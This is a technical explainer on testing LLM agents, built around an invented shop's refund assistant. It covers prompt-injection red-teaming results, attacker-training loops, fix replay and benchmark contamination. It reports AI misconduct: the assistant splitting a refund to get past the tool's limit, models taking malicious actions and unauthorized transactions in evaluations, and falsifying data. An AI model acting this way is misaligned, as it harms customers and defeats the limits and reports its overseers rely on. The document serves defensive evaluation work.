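CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent works on a legitimate task and comes across hidden instructions to do something else. Its staff first spent several days improving the framework. They fixed bugs and removed some low-quality tasks, according to *AgentDojo-Inspect*, published under CAISI's former name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They also added attacks aimed at stealing large amounts of data, sending personalised phishing emails and running a malicious program on the user's computer.

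The strongest attack that came with the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and testers from the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in one of AgentDojo's four environments. On held-out tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

In the second experiment, CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Putting 57% into the formula would give almost 100% for 25 attempts. The measured figure is lower because success rates varied widely between tasks.

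The average also mixed very different kinds of harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to steal and delete the user's largest files and demand a ransom, which succeeded less often but would do far more damage. For the same reason, the shop should report refunds above the limit separately from minor successful attacks, such as getting the assistant to reveal its instructions.

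### Saved attacks and fresh searches

CAISI's 11% and 81% come from two kinds of test. In a replay, the team reruns saved attacks to check whether known failures have returned. In a fresh search, people or software write new attacks against the current version to check whether an attacker can find new failures.

Saved attacks take little enough effort to replay after every change. The inputs stay the same, so the team can compare each attack's results before and after a fix. But one replay of each attack is not enough. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and found that many failed the second time, even against the model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least 50% worked again.

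The result also depends on which model the saved attacks came from. The 44 attacks in that collection that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much more vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the attacks came from a more vulnerable model.

Saving attacks that beat the shop's old assistant creates a subtler problem. Each attack was saved because it worked on that version, perhaps only because of how the system prompt happened to be worded. Almost any rewrite of the prompt will stop some of them, so the new assistant will look safer even if an attacker could beat it just as easily with different wording. When Anthropic compares models on Gray Swan's attack set, it avoids a similar bias by leaving out models that competitors had tailored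 attacks to.

Attack sets need version numbers for the same reason as other scenario sets. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a 2.0% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September the figure was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and changed the filter settings. Results can also depend on the testing code. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* lists results for the same snapshot of GPT-4o from the original software and a reimplementation. The model completed about 69% of ordinary tasks in both, but attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time in one and 31.4% in the other.

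Searching for new attacks is slower and harder to repeat than rerunning saved ones, but it can find attacks that the saved set lacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the defences.

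The results of a search for adversarial inputs depend heavily on who or what is searching. Anthropic's card gives results for two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's attacking software, on the same 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. In these tests, all the models used reasoning and none had Anthropic's extra safeguards against prompt injection.

| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that worked | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that worked | Scenarios broken |
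|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 was the second most resistant of the four models against the earlier attacker and the least resistant against the stronger one. Extra safeguards cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained both versions of Shade on the scenarios used in the test, an advantage few real attackers would have. Anthropic calls the second test a useful stress test and does not treat its rates as a forecast.

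A search for adversarial inputs may find nothing because the search itself is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, tested its model with an automated attacker. The attacker got no feedback to help it improve, so the paper did not count its failure as evidence that the model was safe. The shop can check its own search by running it with the same budget against the unfixed assistant. If the search can't break that version either, it is too weak to test the fix.

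A fix needs both kinds of test, along with a measure of ordinary usefulness, because any one of them can look good when the fix is bad:

| Saved attacks | Fresh search | Ordinary requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Finds nothing | Handled as before | The fix works against attackers of this strength |
| Fail | Finds new attacks | Handled as before | The fix stops only the known attacks |
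| Some still work | Finds nothing | Handled as before | The fix is incomplete and the search was too weak |
| Fail | Finds nothing | Many refused | The assistant has become too cautious |

AgentDojo measures usefulness both with and without an attack. The shop's matched legitimate requests already test usefulness without an attack. To test it during an attack, the team can hide instructions in the delivery note of the $140 coat and check that the honest customer still gets the $140.

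### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, which includes an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company combines searching for attacks with fixing them:

1. A language model, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for successful attacks, writes a prompt injection.
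2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would react and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses this to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.
4. When a new class of attack works, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it. It also uses the records of the attack to improve monitoring, instructions and other safeguards.
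5. OpenAI keeps training updated agents against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that still work.

In one case, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot, so it may find weaknesses before they do. But the post gives no success rates from before and after the update, so readers cannot judge how much the training helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their safeguards.

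When a team uses the same attacker for training and retesting, the agent may have learned to resist only that attacker's techniques. OpenAI partly addresses this by also including techniques from real attacks in its training and retesting loop.

### Whether fixes carry over to new attacks

He and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained it on a mixture of standard attacks and attacks found by an automated attacker, then tested it on kinds of attack left out of training. They also ran an adaptive search, which revises its attacks based on the model's responses.

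| Version of the model | Ordinary tasks completed | Unseen fixed attacks that worked | Adaptive attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Trained on the attacks | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Also trained to check its actions against the user's task | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |

On average, training on attacks made the model more resistant to unseen ones, but it also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. For one family of unseen attacks, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues attribute this increase to a lack of variety, because the automated attacker had mostly produced variations on two patterns. The adaptive results come from only 40 cases, so a single case shifts them by 2.5 percentage points.

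Their final method rewards the attacker for finding strategies it has not used before, and trains the model on the results. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time on both models they tested. Both models are small. The researchers also ran the attacks on their own defence, so an outside team might get more attacks through.

Other 2026 studies also find that a fix protects best against attacks similar to those that prompted it. *TRACER* (2026) reports that its training still helped against reworded attacks, but claims protection only against known or closely related kinds. *LocalAlign* (2026) found that earlier training methods generalised poorly to unseen attacks, while its own method brought attack success rates below 10% in most settings. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts and found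 that training against small changes to words often gave little protection against inserted content, and vice versa.

The shop should therefore test a fix on held-out variants that differ increasingly from the original attack. If the original attacker claimed to be the store manager, one variant could reword that claim, another could use a different excuse, and a third could move the false approval from the chat to the note on the returns form. If the fix stops only the reworded version, the engineer has probably taught the assistant to recognise just one trick.

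A limit inside the refund tool applies however a request is worded, but attackers can look for ways around it. The shop's tool blocks only single payments over the limit, so it misses a large refund split into smaller payments. If the tool added up the payments in each conversation, an attacker could ask for the second part in a new conversation. The team's tests would miss this because the claim they check covers only refunds within one conversation.

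## Reproducing a failure and checking that the fix holds

The invented shop's investigation begins with a customer's message: "You refunded my $340 coat in two payments, and nobody from the returns desk got in touch. Is that right?" The customer was not attacking the assistant, but the assistant got past the refund tool's limit by splitting the payment, as an attacker might. The team has to reproduce this failure before it can tell whether a fix has stopped it.

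### A report that the team can act on

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it (such as through a website, an API or another company's product) and the location, because local laws differ. Most systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

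People who find flaws want short forms, but the people who fix them need detail to work from. One form in the comparison had 7 fields and another had 53. Longpre and colleagues built a form with 6 required fields and up to 30 in all. It shows a question only if earlier answers make it relevant. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or quicker fixes.

Customers cannot know which version of an assistant they talked to, so the shop's software has to record it. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, log each step an agent takes and label all the steps of a conversation with the same identifier. An engineer can then find the whole conversation after a complaint. With such a log, the shop can complete its report without asking the customer for much:

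| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Channel and location | Chat on the shop's US website | Log |
| Date and time | October 8, 2026, 16:20 UTC | Log |
| Version | Application build 5.8.2, system prompt 31, model example-2-2026-08-20 | Log |
| Messages and tool calls | Full text of conversation 88213 | Log |
| What happened | Payments of $200 and $140, no approval on file | Customer, confirmed in the log |
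| What should have happened | No payment; case referred to staff | Refund policy |
| Attempts to repeat it | None | Customer |
| Already public | No | Customer |

The first questions on Longpre and colleagues' form are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. For the shop, both answers are yes, so it should not wait for a finished fix. It adds a temporary rule to the website that sends every refund request for an item priced above $200 straight to staff. The team switches this rule off in its tests, because otherwise the assistant would never receive the requests that cause the failure.

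### Reproducing the failure on the recorded version

The log shows that the assistant looked up the order, requested a refund of $340 and got the error "Single payments above $200 are blocked". It then requested two separate refunds of $200 and $140, and the tool paid both.

The team sets up the build, system prompt and snapshot named in the report, adds a similar order to the test database and runs the conversation 40 times. In 30 runs the assistant refers the case to staff at once. In the other ten it requests $340 and gets the error. It then refers the case to staff in six of those runs and splits the payment in four, so the failure rate is about 10%.

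If all 40 runs had gone well, the team should not dismiss the report, because the log shows that the money went out. It would instead look for a difference between the test and the live conversation, such as another build or a slow order lookup. Organisations that receive many outside reports can be stricter. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection in its Safety Bug Bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This rule reduces the time staff spend investigating flukes, but it would also exclude a fault like the shop's, which occurs in far fewer than half of runs.

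### Reducing it to the smallest case

The customer's conversation has nine messages, including a complaint about the courier. To find out which parts matter, the team changes or removes one part at a time and runs each version 40 times:

| Version of the conversation | Refunds above the limit |
|---|---|
| All nine messages | 4 |
| Without the complaint about the courier | 5 |
| Refund request only | 4 |
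| Refund request only, with the tool's error changed to "Refund refused" | 0 |

If the failure rate were still 10%, all 40 runs would succeed only 1.5% of the time, so the error's wording is probably part of the cause. It mentions single payments, which suggests that smaller ones will go through.

A short scenario is cheaper to run and easier to understand, but after the cuts it may be reproducing a different failure with the same result. Someone should check that the failing runs contain the same tool calls as the customer's conversation. The team also keeps the full conversation, which it added to the scenario set before the baseline.

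### Confirming that the scenario fails before the fix

The team saves the short version as a new scenario, which requires the assistant to pay nothing and refer the case to staff. The set now has 202 scenarios and, under Terminal-Bench's numbering rule, becomes version 3.0.0. The team then runs the new scenario on the old assistant. If the old assistant passes every time, a pass by the new one is no evidence that the fix worked.

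Kohl and colleagues apply the same idea, known as test-driven development, to agents. An engineer writes a test that fails and then changes the code until it passes. Tests written after a repair can easily miss the fault. In *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched the history of 11 Python projects for changes that introduced a fault and later changes that repaired it. For each repair, they ran the tests that developers had edited along with it on both the faulty and the repaired version. Of 522 candidates, 141 did not fail on the faulty version, 48 failed on the repaired one, and only 172 passed all the checks.

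Some of those tests probably had nothing to do with the fault, so the figures don't show how often developers try to write a regression test and fail. The programs were also ordinary software, which doesn't vary between runs the way a language model does. But the shop needs the check just as much, and the check needs more runs.

A test can also fail for a reason unrelated to the fault it is meant to detect. Shi and colleagues did not count failures caused by a missing software library or a badly copied test. The shop's scenario would have the same problem if the coat were missing from the test database, because the assistant might then ask for the order number and never refer the case. Reading a few of the failing transcripts is enough to rule this out.

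### Replaying recorded steps

Only a quarter of the shop's runs reach the tool's error, so most runs don't test how the assistant responds to it. A replay avoids this problem by rerunning the application with some steps supplied from a recording. If the team supplies everything up to the error and lets the model continue from there, the assistant will probably split the payment in about 40% of runs. Six clean replays are then as strong a sign of improvement as 29 clean runs of the whole conversation.

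Which steps should come from the recording depends on what the team has changed:

| What changed | What runs live | What comes from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | The tool and whatever follows it | The model's outputs up to the tool call |
| Model or system prompt | The model | Results from the tools |
| Code that connects the steps | That code | Outputs of the model and all tools |

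*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes how to replay past investigations when changing models. The new model receives the tool results from a past investigation, and the software compares its conclusions with the old model's at each step. Repeating this for 50 past investigations shows how often the two models reach the same verdict.

A recording contains results only for the calls made during the original run. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that a replay needs a rule for calls that are not in the recording. If a new model looks up the courier's delivery note and the recording contains only the order, the software could query a test database or stop with an error. Returning the next recorded result would give the model the wrong information without anyone noticing.

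### Chronicle

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a replay tool for turning an incident into a regression test. The developer marks each point where the application calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and Chronicle saves the input and output each time the application passes one. The engineer later chooses which points run live with new code, and Chronicle supplies the others from the recording. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

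They tested it on six incidents, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call:

| Incident | What the unsafe tool allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | A refund whose size came from the order number | Cap on the amount |
| Invoice | Payment in the wrong currency | Currency check |
| Share trade | A sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000 | Cap on the value |
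| Email | A message to too many people | List of allowed recipients |
| Payout | Payment to a substituted account | Account check |
| File deletion | Deletion of a file in use | Check before deletion |

In each test, the first model call came from the recording, so the tool always received the same dangerous request. The tool and the second model call ran live. Chawla and Koul compared this with a test that took every step from the recording:

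| Version of the tool | Tool runs live | Every step recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Fails in all 6 incidents | Fails in all 6 |
| Repaired | Passes in all 6 | Fails in all 6 |
| With a harmless edit | Passes in all 6 | Fails in all 6 |

The fully recorded test fails every time, whatever the engineer has changed, because it never runs the tool and instead returns the unsafe result recorded on the day of the incident.

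Chawla and Koul then checked whether their tests would detect damage to the repairs. They made 192 altered versions of the repaired tools, each with one small change, such as ≥ in place of >. The cut-point tests detected 51 and the fully recorded tests detected none. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the 141 undetected versions, because the change made no difference on the recorded input. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label. All 141 still blocked the recorded unsafe action.

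The shop would have the same problem if an engineer accidentally changed the limit from "above $200" to "$200 or above". A replay of the recorded $340 request would still pass, but the scenario with a refund of exactly $200 would fail. A saved incident tests only one input, so it cannot replace the rest of the scenario set.

These results show that the mechanism works on small examples. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the repairs and the tests themselves, and they used simulated models that always gave the same output. None of the incidents included loops or retries. Chronicle stops a replay if the application passes a recorded point more or fewer times than before, but it does not detect a change in order. It also cannot control a call that the developer forgot to mark. Because the chosen steps actually run, a tool that makes payments or deletes files has to work on test data.

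### Changing one thing

The shop's team could reword the error message, add a sentence to the system prompt or change the refund tool. The first two would make a split payment less likely, but changing the tool can prevent it. The team changes only the tool, so it will know what made the difference.

Its first version adds up the payments in a conversation and refuses any that would take the total above $200 without approval. Before running the model at all, the team replays the three recorded requests against the new code:

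| Recorded request | Old tool | First fix | Second fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $340 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| $200 | Paid | Paid | Refused |
| $140 | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| Total paid | $340 | $200 | $0 |

The first fix keeps the total within the limit, but it still pays $200 of a refund that needed approval. A test that checked only for totals above $200 would have passed it. The team replaces this fix with one that adds up the prices of all the items the customer is returning and compares the sum with the limit before paying anything.

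The replay shows how the new tool handles old requests, but the model may respond differently once the tool refuses, for example by telling the customer that the money is on its way. The team therefore runs the saved scenario 40 times with everything live, and starts another 40 runs from the first refusal. Every run must end with a referral and no payment. The tool's code is stronger evidence that no payment will be made than 40 clean runs, which would still allow a failure rate of up to 7%. The runs are the only evidence for the referral, because it depends on the model.

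The grader has to check actions here, because a model can reach the same final answer in every run while acting differently. Khatchadourian ran several models repeatedly on invented financial tasks. On one set of 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case it decided to quarantine a faulty record in all three runs, but called the tool for alerting a human in only one. A different order is often harmless, but for the shop a missing call to the referral tool is a failure.

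### Held-out variants and the whole set

A colleague who has not seen the fix now writes held-out variants of the scenario. In one, the customer asks for two payments. In another, the customer returns $180 boots and then mentions a $90 bag three messages later. A third repeats the $340 coat with an approval on file, so the assistant should pay. The colleague also writes the attack variants described in the previous section.

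Suppose one variant fails. The customer paid for a $340 coat with a $170 gift card and put the rest on a credit card, and the new tool reads only the credit card payment. The team can repair this, but because the engineer has now seen the variant, the colleague has to write new ones to test the repair.

Next, the team reruns all 202 scenarios under the recorded conditions, five times each, and compares the results with the old assistant's, as described in the section on run counts. One scenario that used to pass now fails in every run. A customer is owed $30 for a missing button on a $260 jacket, but the assistant refers the request to staff because the tool checks the jacket's full price. The team changes the tool to use the amount owed on each item, then repeats all the tests, starting with the replay, because the earlier results came from the previous version of the tool.

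An overall score can hide losses like this one. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, studied four changes to a coding agent on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They divided the issues into groups in which the agent behaved similarly and counted the groups with more failures after each change:

| Change | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
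| Different family of model | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Newer model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First edit to the prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second edit to the prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the changes raised the total, but each still made some groups worse. The counts probably overstate the damage, because Muse and colleagues counted a group as worse if it had even one more failure, and most groups had fewer than 20 issues. They also chose the groups so that the old agent solved nearly all or nearly none of the issues in each. A group with no failures can only stay the same or get worse, so ordinary variation between runs would produce some of these losses. A team that finds a group has become worse should rerun it before looking for a cause.

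### Releasing the fix gradually

Even a careful set of scenarios misses some things real customers do. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, suggests two ways to find them with less risk. In a shadow deployment, the new version processes real requests, but nobody acts on its outputs. In a limited rollout, a small share of users get the new version, and the team decides in advance what would make it stop the rollout.

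The invented shop has 2,000 conversations a day, of which 20 concern refunds above $200. If 5% of customers get the new assistant, it will handle about one such refund a day. The old assistant, which fails in one run out of ten, would have a 48% chance of handling a week of these refunds without a mistake. A limited rollout is therefore a weak test of this fix, though it will quickly reveal a common fault, such as a crash.

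A shadow deployment can cover all 20 refunds a day, or 140 a week. The old assistant would make about 14 mistakes in those 140. The shop connects the new assistant to a copy of the database so that it cannot pay anyone. The comparison becomes less reliable after the first reply, because the customer is answering the old assistant, so the team can compare only the first few actions.

The temporary rule on the website complicates both methods because it keeps refund requests for expensive items from reaching the assistant. The team has to send copies of those requests to the shadow version, and later switch the rule off for the customers in the limited rollout.

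The shop also keeps the old build, system prompt, tool definitions and document index together so that it can roll back the release, and practises restoring them beforehand. It rolls back after a single unapproved refund above $200, or if the share of small refunds referred to staff doubles. Rolling back doesn't recover money already paid out, which is another reason to start with few customers.

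### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

*Anthropic's A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard these steps can be in a large system. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults in the company's servers made some of Claude's answers worse:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | Worse answers | Corrected routing from September 4 |
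| A wrong setting on some servers | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on September 2 |
| New code for choosing tokens triggered a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chips | Late August | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choices | Rollbacks from September 4, then a different method |

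Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the evaluations were noisy. The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, so even if it had turned a pass into a fail on every affected request, a score would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

On August 29, a change to how servers shared work sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change because it seemed routine. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported,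 which made the faults harder to reproduce.

The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Anthropic added a workaround, and engineers later traced the problem to a rounding mismatch between calculations that used 16-bit numbers and others that used 32-bit. They reproduced the problem in a short piece of code, rewrote the part that chooses tokens and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

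The workaround had also hidden a second fault. The software used a faster, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. A test for the rounding problem could have passed while this fault remained.

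Anthropic saw the fault on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but they rolled back the code there as a precaution. The company then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which was slightly less efficient.

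The rollback on Sonnet 4 was sensible, because going back had little downside and the same code had caused harm elsewhere. But it could not establish that Sonnet 4 had ever had the fault. A team that rolls back without reproducing a failure should record that it did so, because it has no failing scenario to rerun to detect the fault if somebody restores the code later.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish better between working and broken versions, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems its users reach. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The history of the workaround is the most useful part for the shop. Once the new refund tool is in use, the shop's temporary rule on the website and its old block on single payments will both look unnecessary. Removing either is a separate change, and the team should rerun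 the whole set without it first.

### When to run the set again

A fix that works today can stop working after a change somewhere else. Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it automatically after any of these changes:

- a new model version or provider
- a change to the prompt templates or to the way the application searches its documents
- a major update to the documents themselves

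This list leaves out tools, which Muse and colleagues include along with inference settings and the surrounding code. The shop needs all of these because its failure came from the wording of a tool's error message.

A new model needs testing even if it is better overall. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) compared models that have long since been replaced and found that GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at including the imports its code needed. To reveal changes of this kind, the shop's replay tests have to run the new model live instead of taking the model's outputs from a recording.

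Zhou also recommends periodically rerunning selected tests on the system customers use, which can catch unannounced changes. The shop could run 20 scenarios every night and the whole set once a month. If a nightly result drops, the team can compare the current versions and settings with those in the last good test record.

The framework comes from Zhou's work on an assistant for clinical research software. Nobody has yet tested it across several organisations, and it does not specify pass rates or other thresholds. Its list of triggers is a reasonable starting point, but a team has to set its own rules for blocking a release.

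### Running everything or a selection

Zhou suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new provider might require running all the scenarios and a new search for attacks, while a small prompt edit might require only some of the scenarios.

It is hard to tell which edits are small. The first prompt edit in Muse and colleagues' study mainly changed the instructions for handing in finished work, by renaming a command and stating that the agent could do nothing more after using it. The share of issues solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and more than half of the groups got worse. Some of the drop may be chance, but few engineers would have expected such an edit to affect how well the agent repairs software. Anthropic had a similar experience in April 2026 with its limits on the length of Claude Code's replies.

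CASPER, a method from Muse and colleagues, chooses tests by evidence instead. It runs one to four tests from each group on the new version. A classifier (a small statistical model) then uses the change in failures to predict which groups have got worse, and the team examines those first. With 52 groups, this takes 52 to 208 runs instead of 500.

On changes it had not seen in training, the classifier found between 66% and 88% of the groups that had got worse. Its rankings beat a random order in every comparison, but Muse and colleagues did not compare them with simpler rules, such as running the tests that had failed before. They studied only coding agents, and a team in another field would have to choose new measures of the agent's behaviour and tune the method again.

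Running only a selection makes sense when the whole set takes days or costs thousands of dollars. The shop's baseline of 1,005 runs took less than five hours, so the shop can run everything before each release and needs a selection only for the many small edits in between. Replay tests of the refund tool can run after every code change because they don't call the model.

When the shop edits the prompt, it always tests the scenarios where a failure would do the most harm, the past failures with their matched legitimate requests, and a random sample of the rest. It draws a new sample each time so that every scenario is eventually tested. The team writes this rule into its dated plan before it sees any results.

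## How far a passed test can be applied

After testing its fix, the invented shop's team has a test record that fully supports this claim: "On November 3, 2026, application build 5.9.3, running on model snapshot example-2-2026-08-20, paid no refund above $200 without approval in 1,010 runs of scenario set 3.0.0." But the shop's manager wants to know whether the assistant will follow the limit with real customers next month, and the team needs more evidence to answer that.

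| Extending the claim to | What could differ | Evidence the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Other wordings | The model may follow a rule in one phrasing and miss it in another | Held-out variants from several writers |
| Other languages | The model may misread the request, and so may the grader | Scenarios by fluent speakers, and a grader checked in each language |
| Longer conversations | Some problems appear only after many messages | Long scenarios, with a check on every message and tool call |
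| Other users | Customers ask for things that testers did not think of | Tests with outsiders, and samples of real conversations |
| Another application using the same model | The prompt, tools and limits | A separate test of that application |
| A later version | Anything in the test record | A rerun of the whole set |
| Rare events | The test may give them no chance to happen | Many more runs, or a safeguard in code |

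Small changes in the wording of instructions can greatly change a test's result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model worked on simulated cybersecurity problems. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). A team that had tested only the second wording would have reported only the lower failure rate.

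A result from one application is equally weak evidence about another. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately tricky office tasks, with and without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. If the shop reused its model in a new assistant for suppliers, the refund tests would be weak evidence of how that assistant would behave.

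A passed test is hardest to apply when the failure is rare. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave models a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

Suppose 450 of the shop's 1,010 runs involved refunds that needed approval. With no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for those scenarios is about 0.7%. The shop gets about 7,300 such requests a year, so even if they resembled the test scenarios, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 50 wrong refunds a year. The new check in the refund tool is better evidence that there will be fewer.

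### How a fixed set loses value

A score on a fixed set of test items can rise without the system getting better at the task. One cause is contamination, when the items or their answers end up in a model's training data. Another is repeated tuning against the same items.

Tuning can raise a score by luck alone. If an engineer tries 20 versions of the system prompt on the shop's 50 evaluation scenarios, and each version independently has an 80% chance of passing each scenario, the best version will score about 90% on average.

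Rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores is a known practice in the AI industry, according to Fortune (2026). Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the GPT-6 Astra card did not even give the number of items in one internal test.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI developers widely used it to measure progress in programming. Its 500 problems come from 12 public Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and it passes if the new code passes tests the model has not seen.

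OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed.

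The audit covered only problems that were difficult for models, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But the roughly 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement.

The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting.

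OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers while asking questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model remembered, so nobody can calculate how much of any score came from memory.

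OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes, but one part of the audit found 200 broken tasks, which leaves only 531 sound ones. At least 56 of the passes must therefore have come from broken tasks. This is possible because some of the tests were so incomplete that an unfinished repair could pass.

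### Private items, rotation and fresh variants

Each way of protecting a test set makes some comparisons harder:

| Remedy | What it helps against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Training on the items | Outsiders cannot check the items or run their own systems on them |
| Rotation (replacing some items regularly) | Training and repeated tuning | Old and new scores are not comparable until the team runs both versions on the same items |
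| Fresh variants of existing items | Memorized wording and repeated tuning | A variant may be easier or harder than the original |

A team that wants to publish its test items can put them behind a password or add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers remove the files from their training data. The marker doesn't make results less comparable, but it works only if every developer filters for it. OpenAI also recommends having experts write test items privately. It did this for GDPval, a test of professional work, and calls the approach resource-intensive because trained reviewers have to grade the answers.

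The shop's scenarios are already private, but the team sends them to the model's provider with every run. The team should check that its contract forbids the provider from training on them.

Fresh scenarios can also reveal how much of an improvement came from tuning to the old ones. In this invented example, the team runs the assistant from before and after a month of prompt changes on 50 old scenarios and 50 new ones:

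| Assistant | Old scenarios | Fresh scenarios |
|---|---|---|
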